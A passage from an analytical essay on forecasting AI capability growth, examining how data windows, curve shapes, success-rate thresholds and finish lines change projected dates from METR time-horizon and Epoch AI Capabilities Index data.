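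The analysts compared the broken line with a single straight one using AIC and BIC, which measure fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. Adding the break reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, and the analysts put the evidence at 5.7 to 1 in favour of the break. But they counted the break date as one ordinary parameter, which does not fully account for the search for the best date. With 17 models, BIC adds about 2.8 points per parameter, so counting the search as one more parameter would cut the broken line's BIC advantage from 3.4 points to 0.6, almost a tie.

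The conclusion also depends on how likely a break seemed beforehand. A commenter on the blog post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggested starting with odds such as 4 to 1 in favor of a single line. Epoch AI's ratio would turn those into odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favor of a break.

When Epoch AI resampled its record-setting models 2,000 times, a broken line scored better than an unbroken one about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. So the break usually remains when some models are left out. But samples drawn from data with a bend will usually have one too, and resampling doesn't measure how often a steady trend would produce such a bend by chance.

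The break date of 8 April is very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. On METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, whereas *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* put the break in February or March. When that analysis was repeated with a random fifth of the models removed each time, 90% of the break dates fell between January 2023 and May 2024, which excludes October 2024.

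Epoch AI also had to choose how far back the data for this search should go. The index normally leaves out models released before 2023. Epoch AI relaxed that rule to add about a year of data, but went no further because it had only two models from 2019 and 2020. It reports that leaving out the added data does not substantially change its conclusions.

### The year after GPT-4

Later data support the faster rate. By June 2026, the best score had risen from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, a gain of 9.4 points in under seven months. The gain would have been 8.6 points at 15.5 points a year, and 6.3 at 11.4 points a year, the average rate from December 2021 to November 2025. No model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, when its score was two points below the fitted trend but still within the prediction interval.

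In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to non-reasoning models. It found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, which Epoch AI judged the first frontier model in its standard data.

Refitting both lines to the published scores, with one model left out at a time, gives these rates in points per year:

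| Line | All models | Without its first model | Without any one other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (13 models) | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.8 to 14.6 |
| Non-reasoning (10 models) | 6.4 | 10.8 | 5.8 to 6.4 |

The rate for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, while the rate for reasoning models hardly depends on any single model. Reasoning models improved 2.2 times as fast as non-reasoning models if GPT-4 is included, but only 1.3 times as fast if it is left out. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the next model on the line, scored only a third of a point higher almost a year later. From then until February 2025, non-reasoning models gained about 11 points a year.

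There is no good reason to delete GPT-4, since the slow year after it was real. But that year may have been a pause in otherwise fast progress after an unusually strong model, rather than the end of a slower era. In the longer data set, the best score was already rising by about 13 points a year between December 2021 and GPT-4, although scores that old are very uncertain.

An analyst who only wants the current rate can ignore the start date, because the recent slope is about the same either way. The start date matters more to the argument that progress has accelerated once and will therefore accelerate again. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026, so the figures may shift slightly.

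### Reasoning models or noise?

A plausible cause strengthens the case for a real break. Around 2024, developers released the first reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct result. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this training made models better at long sequences of actions, which METR's tasks require.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. This is better evidence than a break date found by searching the data, since the split follows a known difference between models. But the analysts chose the split after their earlier work had found a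 break in 2024, so it was not a new hypothesis. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and some joined or left this group when the analysts dropped a single observation.

The timing fits less well, because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. In METR's data, several earlier models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster line. Developers may have used reinforcement learning on programming before they released reasoning models, as some readers of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suspected of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That could explain the earlier break, but the explanation is hard to test if the date of its cause is so flexible.

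Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could easily go undetected. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. A forecast whose endpoint involves other kinds of work may need a different slope.

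Even if the break is real, it is unclear which slope to extend. Kwa and colleagues thought the new training was more likely to raise the long-run rate, but they also considered that it might be a one-time boost from easy gains. In that case, a window starting in 2024 would measure a temporary rate, and the older, slower trend could predict later years better.

Analysts are already proposing newer breaks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cautions that one piece of evidence, on agentic tasks, is a single data point and may reflect a jump in training compute that developers can't sustain. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design machine-learning experiments. Its main measure, which compares the computing time a human expert and a model need to reach the same score, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months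 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) afterwards. But the models' final scores in the same runs, ignoring computing time, showed no acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months.

As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model. This moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The earlier date assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue.

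## How much does the shape of the curve matter?

The dates so far are based on exponential growth in time horizons, with at most one change of rate. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) kept the data fixed and varied the curve.

Moss used results from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR scores the models before it fits a trend, but Moss did both in one Bayesian model, so that uncertainty about the scores carries over to the dates. Educational testers have used models of this kind since the 1960s. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the chance of success depends on the gap between an AI's ability and a task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, but two one-hour tasks can still differ. Moss then let ability follow one of four trends over time:

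- A linear trend means exponential growth in the time horizon.
- A quadratic trend adds a squared term, which here makes the doubling time shrink steadily.
- A power law can bend upwards or downwards. In this fit it bent upwards.
- A saturating trend is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

All four curves fit the data about equally well, but they give very different dates for reaching a 50% time horizon of one month or 125 years. Moss associates the 125-year horizon with the automated coder in the AI Futures Model.

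| Trend | One month: mean date | 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | July 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | June 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

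Without the saturating trend, the mean dates differ by ten months for the one-month horizon and 31 months for the 125-year horizon. Each interval is conditional on its curve being correct. For the 125-year horizon, the linear trend's interval covers 28 months, while the three intervals together run from July 2028 to October 2033, more than five years.

Moss apparently counts a month as about 730 hours, round the clock, while METR uses 167 working hours. Moss puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success at about 21 minutes in February 2025, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about April 2028, but Moss's table for 80% success gives February 2029, which fits a 730-hour month. The longer month delays the linear forecast by about nine months, so Moss's dates aren't directly comparable with METR's.

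On the same assumption, the linear trend would reach a 40-hour horizon around March 2027. Faisal reports a work-week horizon for November 2026, about four months earlier. This is only weak evidence for the upward-bending curves, because four months is less than one doubling time and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

### Reliability and shape together

Moss also calculated dates for 80% success, which can mean two things. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, while the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For the newest model in the data, the typical horizon was around 110 minutes and the marginal horizon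 about 5 minutes. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

Moss first described METR's figures as typical horizons, and therefore about ten times too long. METR researchers replied that their curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, which brings it closer to the marginal definition. Moss withdrew the description but kept the estimates. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss had overestimated how much tasks vary by including tasks whose human completion times were researchers' guesses.

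The effect on the date depends on the curve, whichever estimate is right. Switching from typical to marginal horizons delays the one-month date by 20 months under the linear trend, 14 under the power law and 11 under the quadratic. The switch requires several more doublings in every case, but later doublings take less time on an accelerating curve. An error in level causes a fixed delay per doubling only under exponential growth.

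### Why the past does not settle the shape

Moss compared the four trends with a leave-one-out score. The analyst hides one result, fits the model to all the others and notes how probable the fitted model makes the hidden result, then repeats this for every result and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. A curve that merely fits the noise scores badly, because the noise in the other results doesn't help predict the hidden one.

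Moss treats the four trends as tied, even though the best and worst scored about six points apart. Taken literally, that gap means the best trend gives the hidden results about 400 times the probability that the worst does. But the score sums over thousands of results, and slightly better predictions for a few odd ones can produce a gap of that size.

The test also provides little evidence of how well a trend predicts the distant future. When one of GPT-5's results is hidden, hundreds of its other results still show its ability. A trend can therefore score well by fitting existing models closely, regardless of what it predicts for later ones.

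A slight curve in the trend is enough to make linear and curved forecasts differ widely. Suppose the models are spread evenly over two years and the true trend curves slightly upwards. By the end of the data, the curve might be a quarter of a doubling, or 19%, above the best-fitting straight line, which is well within the error for a single model. If the line and the curve both continue for another three years, the gap grows to almost six doublings.

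A longer series helps a great deal. With six years of data, the same quarter of a doubling would grow to only about 1.4 doublings over the next three years. A METR researcher made a similar point in reply to Moss, since METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher expected most of the curves to fit the older models poorly, leaving the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards.

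Moss then added the older models and fitted the trends again. The leave-one-out scores differed by at most about three points, so even with the extra years no curve was clearly best. Growth also speeds up around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. A longer series helps only if the same curve holds throughout, and here it probably did not.

This makes shape and start date partly the same choice. An analyst who thinks the rate changed once, in 2024, can start there and draw a straight line, while one who thinks growth has been accelerating all along can keep the older AI models and draw a curve. Moss wanted to try two joined lines but didn't because the statistical models take so long to run. Epoch AI's comparison included separate lines, which did only slightly better than several smoothly accelerating curves.

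### A singularity whose date the data cannot fix

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible date, and then raises the probability of dates that make the observed results more likely. Here the results hardly changed the probabilities, so the estimated date was essentially the one Moss had assumed.

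The simplest curve of this type, the hyperbola, shows how that can happen:

horizon = A / (T − t)^q

Here t is the current date, T is the date of the singularity, A sets the level and q sets how abruptly the curve shoots up. The curve's growth rate is q / (T − t). If an analyst moves the singularity further away and raises q in proportion, the present growth rate stays the same. To match a doubling time of 4.3 months, q must be about 3.9 if the singularity is two years away and about 19 if it is ten years away. The two curves differ in how quickly the growth rate has been rising, which is the hardest thing to estimate from a short, noisy series. As T and q increase together in this way, the hyperbola approaches an ordinary exponential.

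The 2025 blog post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted this curve to METR's horizons soon after METR had measured GPT-5. The singularity fell on 6 November 2025 with q = 1, and each further unit of q delayed it by about six months, to December 2027 for q = 5. The post then ruled out values of q above 3, on the grounds that comparable exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and that an AI able to do month-long tasks should be only a few months from doing tasks of any length.

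So the forecast depended on an argument from outside the data. The remaining dates ran from November 2025 to 15 November 2026. The last nearly matched the date of an old singularity forecast based on human population. All these dates have passed, and reported horizons are still finite.

The post's main evidence was that the hyperbola fitted better than an exponential. With q = 1, its mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. A commenter, gjm, checked the published code and found that the two fits had used different methods. The author had fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the horizons and the exponential by minimising squared errors in their logarithms, then compared both by their errors in the horizons. When gjm fitted the exponential by the hyperbola's method, its total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author confirmed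 the correction and put a notice at the top of the post.

The original post contained another hint that the data did not favour a singularity. Its fit kept improving as q rose, and a hyperbola with a large q is nearly an exponential.

### Squared minutes and squared doublings

The mistake mattered so much because the two methods give the models very different weights. The table shows how much two errors add to the total under each method.

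| Error in the fitted curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high for GPT-2 (2 seconds) | 0.09 | 11 |
| 10% too high for GPT-5 (137 minutes) | 188 | 0.02 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small error on GPT-5 counts about 2,000 times as much as the tenfold error on GPT-2. A curve chosen to minimise this total will fit the newest models closely and be barely affected by the oldest. When errors are measured in logarithms, an error of a given percentage counts the same for every model.

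Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits METR's data better than fitting the horizon in minutes. Least squares works best when the errors are about equally large at every point. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so they are about equal on a log scale but not in minutes. METR's interval for a strong model often extends by a factor of two each way, which is hours for Claude Opus 4.6 but would be seconds for GPT-2.

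An analyst may still have good reasons to care most about recent models, but can give them more weight openly by starting the fitting window later. Fitting the curve in units of minutes has much the same effect, but readers are less likely to notice it.

### An S-curve and its ceiling

In February 2026, the same mismatch supported the opposite conclusion. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max:

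horizon = ceiling × σ(a × date + b)

The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year peaks, came out at 6 June 2025.

The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the errors were measured in raw horizons, which Ge and colleagues had used to fit the S-curve, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and say they aren't attempting a rigorous forecast.

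Another entry in their table shows why the errors are weak evidence about the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues also fitted a more flexible exponential model, with separate terms for basic ability and reasoning. With the reasoning term set to zero, this model becomes METR's exponential, so its smallest possible error can't be larger than METR's. But its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. They had fitted this model to the success and failure of individual runs, not to the horizons, so the differences in error partly reflect the fitting method.

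The S-curve implies a ceiling that can be tested against later models. At the inflection point, σ equals one half, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value there. Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but METR's scores from that summer give a good idea of it. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve passing between them in early June would be at about 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 3 hours 20 minutes. If the curve were 20 minutes higher at that point, the ceiling would still be only four hours.

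METR had already published a higher figure, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. That estimate alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because its confidence interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes. But on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon, as corrected in March, is about 12 hours. Even the lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is above four hours. By November, the reported horizon was about ten times the ceiling, though on a different set of tasks.

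This S-curve failed within months. The conference version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, still places the inflection point in the past. METR had warned that small differences in data from only the early part of an S-curve can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". An analyst could fit a new S-curve to the 2026 models and get a higher ceiling, but the next few models might exceed that too.

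That doesn't rule out S-curves in general. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay, complains about the stock reply that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but grants that it is technically true because every process meets physical or practical limits. Still, the reply is of little use to a forecaster without an estimate of the ceiling. A ceiling at a ten-year horizon would leave every one-month forecast almost unchanged.

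### Growth in waves

Ge and colleagues' second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning added to it:

horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Base and reasoning follow separate S-curves, and c and g are constants. The idea is that base models improved quickly until scaling them became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall growth going. The fit puts the midpoint for base models at 21 November 2024 and for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

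They also prove a more general result about the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially before the first midpoint, then grows at a falling percentage rate as each technology levels off, and flattens after the last midpoint. A long exponential trend can therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, in which case it ends when they stop.

This is a plausible account of the past, but it forecasts a plateau only because the model has no third wave. An analyst in 2023 who built the same model with one wave would have predicted a plateau just before reasoning models arrived. The fitted curve contains no information about whether research will produce another wave.

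The two-wave model has not failed as clearly as the single S-curve. After June 2026, its reasoning term can at most double, and its base term can grow by less than that because it was already past halfway. The fitted horizon can therefore grow less than fourfold. At the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal reports, actual horizons would grow fourfold in about seven months, by January 2027. If they are still growing at that rate later in the year, two waves will not have been enough to describe the growth.

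### What a high R² can show

Kwa and colleagues considered more flexible curves but decided against them. They had only 12 frontier models, and they thought a curve with more parameters would be more likely to fit noise than to improve the forecast. An exponential has just two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate, and it already gave an R² of at least 0.96, while straight-line growth in hours and a hyperbola fitted poorly. A more flexible curve, such as a double exponential, can match an ordinary exponential almost perfectly over the period of the data and then rise much faster.

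R² is the share of the variation in the plotted values that the fitted line accounts for. On a logarithmic scale covering a 3,300-fold increase, a value of 0.96 is good evidence that growth was roughly exponential rather than, say, a fixed number of minutes per year. Individual models can still be far from the line. If the 12 models were spread evenly over the scale, they would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6.

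A longer series also raises R² even when accuracy doesn't improve. With the same scatter around the line, a two-year series covering five doublings would have an R² of only about 0.78. Extending the series back to GPT-2 therefore made the fit look better without necessarily improving the forecast.

R² is also poor at detecting a change in growth. Suppose the growth rate had tripled steadily over the six years, with no noise. A straight line through the logarithms would still have an R² of 0.98. The R² would be the same if the rate had instead fallen steadily to a third of its starting value. Both histories can have an average doubling time of 207 days, but growth at the end would be much faster in the first, so they would support very different forecasts.

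| Growth rate over six years | R² of a straight line | Final doubling time | Wait from o3 to 167 hours at the final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled | 0.98 | 138 days | 2.5 years |
| Constant | 1.00 | 207 days | 3.7 years |
| Fell to a third | 0.98 | 414 days | 7.4 years |

Both noise and a bend in the trend lower R², so the R² of 0.96 to 0.98 for METR's data is compatible with all three curve shapes. Plotting the errors against time would be more useful because a bend leaves a pattern. If the trend is accelerating, the oldest and newest models lie above the fitted line and the middle ones below it. Even a perfect fit to the past describes only the conditions under which those models were built.

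Kwa and colleagues' case for the exponential therefore rests on its simplicity when data are scarce. The exponential is a reasonable default for the next few doublings, where the candidate curves are still close together, but its simplicity gives little support to a date ten or more doublings away. Choosing a curve that far out requires an argument about what drives growth, and such arguments support both faster and slower growth. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, assumes superexponential growth. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, but they also thought that AI would probably take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for a one-month horizon. The latest reported horizons have just entered that range, so if they were right about automation, their exponential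 should soon start to predict dates that are too late.

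## How much do the metric and the finish line matter?

After choosing the data and the shape of the curve, a forecaster must still decide what the curve should measure and what level it must reach. METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, but someone who wants to delegate work to an AI may need it to succeed 80% or 99% of the time. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon and makes the forecast date later.

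### From 50% success to 99%

METR reads horizons for other success rates off the same logistic curve. Barry's research note, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), gives the formula:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For 80% success, the term in brackets equals 1/4. If β is 0.87, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days.

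The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, the agent has to get through all of them, and its risk of failing is the same for every minute the work would take a person. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive sample:

probability of success = (1/2)^(t / h)

The 50% horizon h is the half-life, and t is the human time for the task. This would explain why a model that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this half-life model, the horizon at success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

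The table compares the two curves. The delays assume that horizons at every success rate double at the same pace.

| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon, logistic (β = 0.87) | Share of 50% horizon, half-life | Delay if doubling takes 207 days | Delay if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/5 | 1/3 | 11–16 months | 6–8 months |
| 90% | 1/12 | 1/7 | 19–25 months | 10–13 months |
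| 99% | 1/200 | 1/70 | 3.5–4.3 years | 22–27 months |
| 99.9% | 1/2,800 | 1/700 | 5.4–6.5 years | 34–41 months |

(Ord's own list also gives 1/70 for 99.9%, which must be a misprint, since the formula gives about 1/700.)

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the forecast date by about as much as many of the choices in earlier sections. Raising it to 99.9% delays the date far more, but nobody has measured horizons at that level. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could pass more than 98% of the tasks, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

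Ord judged that the half-life curve, which has one parameter per model instead of two, fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, but did not test this formally. Barry later tried a Weibull survival curve, which is more flexible and includes Ord's curve as a special case. It predicted held-out tasks about as well as METR's standard curve. The data are therefore consistent with both, and choosing between them moves an 80% date by only a few months.

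Ord also noticed that human success falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would imply. METR's contractors succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes. The pattern may also come from pooling people of different ability, since the weaker ones fail early and success on longer tasks mostly reflects the stronger ones.

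The 80% horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's logistic curve has only two parameters, so results at one end affect the fit at the other. When Barry made Claude Opus 4.6's record on tasks under 15 minutes perfect, its 50% horizon fell, as an earlier section described, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The gap between the two horizons shrank from more than three doublings to about two. Alternatives to METR's curve that lower recent models' 50% horizons often raise their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. So a forecaster who switches from the 50% to the 80% horizon may add a delay that comes partly from the curve's shape.

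### Typical tasks and random tasks

Moss estimated 80% horizons for tasks of average difficulty and for tasks picked at random. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 22, but choosing between them moves the forecast dates by less than two years.

A factor of 22 is only about 4.5 doublings, which take 19 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. Under the linear trend, this delay is the same whether the finish line is one month or 125 years. Under the accelerating curves, the delay for the 125-year finish line is only 10 to 12 months.

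METR's 80% figure for the newest model was about eight times Moss's figure for a random task. If METR is right, the linear forecast for random tasks is about 13 months earlier. Deciding between the two figures would require better measurements of how long the tasks take people. The statistician who replied to Moss thought that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, so the lengths of the rest were estimates.

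### Measuring models against people

A fixed success rate is an odd standard for human-level work, since people fail at long tasks too. METR also fitted a success curve to its contractors' attempts. Extending that curve to 167 hours, or one month of work, implies a success rate of about 7%, so a model with a one-month horizon at 50% success would be far more reliable than the contractors at tasks of that length.

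The human-relative horizon avoids this problem. It is the longest task on which a model is still at least as reliable as METR's contractors. If success curves for both have the form log-odds = α − β × log₂(minutes), they cross at:

human-relative horizon = 2^((α of model − α of humans) / (β of model − β of humans))

For GPT-5, the crossing comes at 269 minutes, about twice its 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The contractors' own 50% horizon was 98 minutes. This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months over the period in which METR's horizon doubled about every seven months, so the choice of metric changes the growth rate as well as the level.

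Claude Opus 4.5's curve was nearly as shallow as the contractors', with a β of 0.40 compared with 0.38. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

METR has warned that its contractors may not have had strong enough incentives to succeed. Their fitted curve gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would manage 50%, using them as the standard cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes. It also reverses the ranking of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5's horizon is a billion times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 440 minutes when the contractors are the standard, but slightly shorter than its 39.4 minutes when the hypothetical stronger group is.

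This happens because the calculation divides by the difference between the two slopes, which is close to zero. Suppose the model's α exceeds the human one by 1.2. If the slopes differ by 0.2, the horizon is 64 minutes. If they differ by 0.1, it is 68 hours, and if they differ by 0.05, it is 32 years. A small error in either slope can therefore change the horizon enormously, and the effect is largest just as the model catches up, when forecasters are most interested in the answer.

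It would be safer to compare success rates at the task lengths METR tested. Opus 4.5's fitted curve is above the contractors' throughout that range, which is informative and requires no claim about 840,000-year tasks. Even that comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because METR notes that contractors often failed for reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of the task.

### Is the exponential in the models or in the scale?

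A more basic problem with all these metrics is that test scores rank models without showing how far apart they are. A student who scores 80% on an exam probably knows more than one who scores 40%, but not necessarily twice as much. The next ten points might be harder or easier to gain than the last ten, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The same applies to claims about the shape of AI progress. METR's chart of horizons in hours curves steeply upwards, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises in nearly straight lines. Both start from an ability score based on a logistic curve. Epoch AI plots that score directly, but METR's score is the logarithm of a time, so a straight-line rise in it becomes exponential when converted back into hours. The exponential shape may therefore reflect the choice of unit more than the models' progress.

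The time people take on tasks suggests why measuring ability in hours would stretch the scale. A harder problem tends to take a person several times as long, not a fixed number of minutes longer, and completion times for a single task also vary by multiples. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, steady gains in a model's ability produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

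Treating hours as a direct measure of ability also leads to strange conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. By that measure, the step between two versions of one product would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The choice of tests can also distort the scale. In Epoch AI's index, benchmarks from 2024 or later separate strong models from weak ones about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's trend speeds up at roughly the point where models have mastered the very short tasks and their scores start to depend on the longer ones. If the newer benchmarks and longer tasks are more sensitive, steady progress would look like an acceleration in both measures at about the same time.

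That error is possible but has not been demonstrated. Epoch AI's formula already allows for differences in sensitivity, though it assumes the same basic curve for every benchmark. In METR's early analysis, the 2024 models improved unusually fast even on the longer tasks alone, which the switch from short to long tasks can't explain. Both points rest on limited data, so the 2024 acceleration is still less certain than it would appear from two separate charts.

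Relabelling the axis does not change the date at which a given curve crosses the finish line, but it does affect which curve looks simple enough to extend. In the simplified version of METR's method from an earlier section, a model with 100% accuracy has a horizon of 30 hours, the length of the longest task. An analyst who extends accuracy in a straight line has to stop there and cannot represent a 167-hour finish line, which is two and a half doublings further on. An analyst who extends the logarithm of the horizon can reach 167 hours, but does so without noticing that the line has passed the longest task.

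The best reply to this objection is that human time has a meaning outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian call METR's approach of tying a model's ability to such a quantity "capability anchoring." Two of their conditions for it to work are that human time predicts which tasks an AI will fail and that equal multiples of time represent similar steps in difficulty. On METR's software tasks, the first condition holds well overall, but the second fails on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

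The reply therefore justifies using hours to forecast an arrival date, but not to measure how much more capable one model is than another. Hours give the date a definite meaning, because researchers can time people on a set of tasks and check whether a model completes half of them. A forecaster who wants to know when that will happen doesn't need a true scale of intelligence.

### Other kinds of work

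Human time is also less useful outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and found some kinds of task for which length hardly matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slight decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but that figure is a poor measure of how hard the questions are. In a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job was not significantly related to how likely OpenAI's o1 was to complete it.

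Where a horizon made sense, its length varied widely by type of task. For mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For visual computer use, such as operating ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates.

A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach the July 2025 level of software about two years later. Part of the gap may have had a narrow cause, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of failures on one of the two benchmarks, according to its creators. A single improvement could close such a gap faster than the trend implies.

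Progress was slower in self-driving, where Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate, eight doublings take more than 13 years, compared with less than three years at four months each. METR used a different method for driving, and its other estimates are noisy too, especially for computer use, where it had to assume how steep the success curve was.

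These domains are also not a representative sample of work. Researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills where they expect progress soon, and METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that none of the nine domains covers. The gap can be even larger for physical work. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

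METR's newest results, from November 2026, show a similar gap in judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. One round of results can't show how quickly that gap is closing. A forecast of full automation needs the trend for whichever skill is automated last, and that may be a skill nobody has measured yet.

### One month, one year or 125 years

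Even within software, forecasters use very different finish lines. The table starts from the horizon of one work week that Faisal reports for November 2026. It uses 40 hours for a work week and 2,000 working hours for a year.

| Finish line | Working hours | Doublings left | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 2.1 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
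| One year | 2,000 | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 125 years | 250,000 | 12.6 | autumn 2030 | early 2034 |

The longest finish line is 1,500 times the shortest, but their forecast dates are only about three years apart at the faster rate and six years apart at the slower rate.

Kwa and colleagues had a second reason for choosing one month, besides the time a new employee takes to become useful. They cite the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that can outperform most knowledgeable people on any task, when those people are given a month, would surpass humans at founding companies, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is narrower, because they tested only software and research tasks. A reader who forgets that restriction will apply the same date to a broader finish line.

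Forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as a stand-in for an AI that could take over the coding at an AI company. No person could complete a task that long, so nobody can time one. The "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027* is a similar milestone, an AI that can do the coding work of a company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. Neither description contains a number of hours, so the analyst has to supply one. Forecasters have used 80% horizons from about three years to 125 years for such a system, a range of 5.4 doublings. Those doublings take 19 months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

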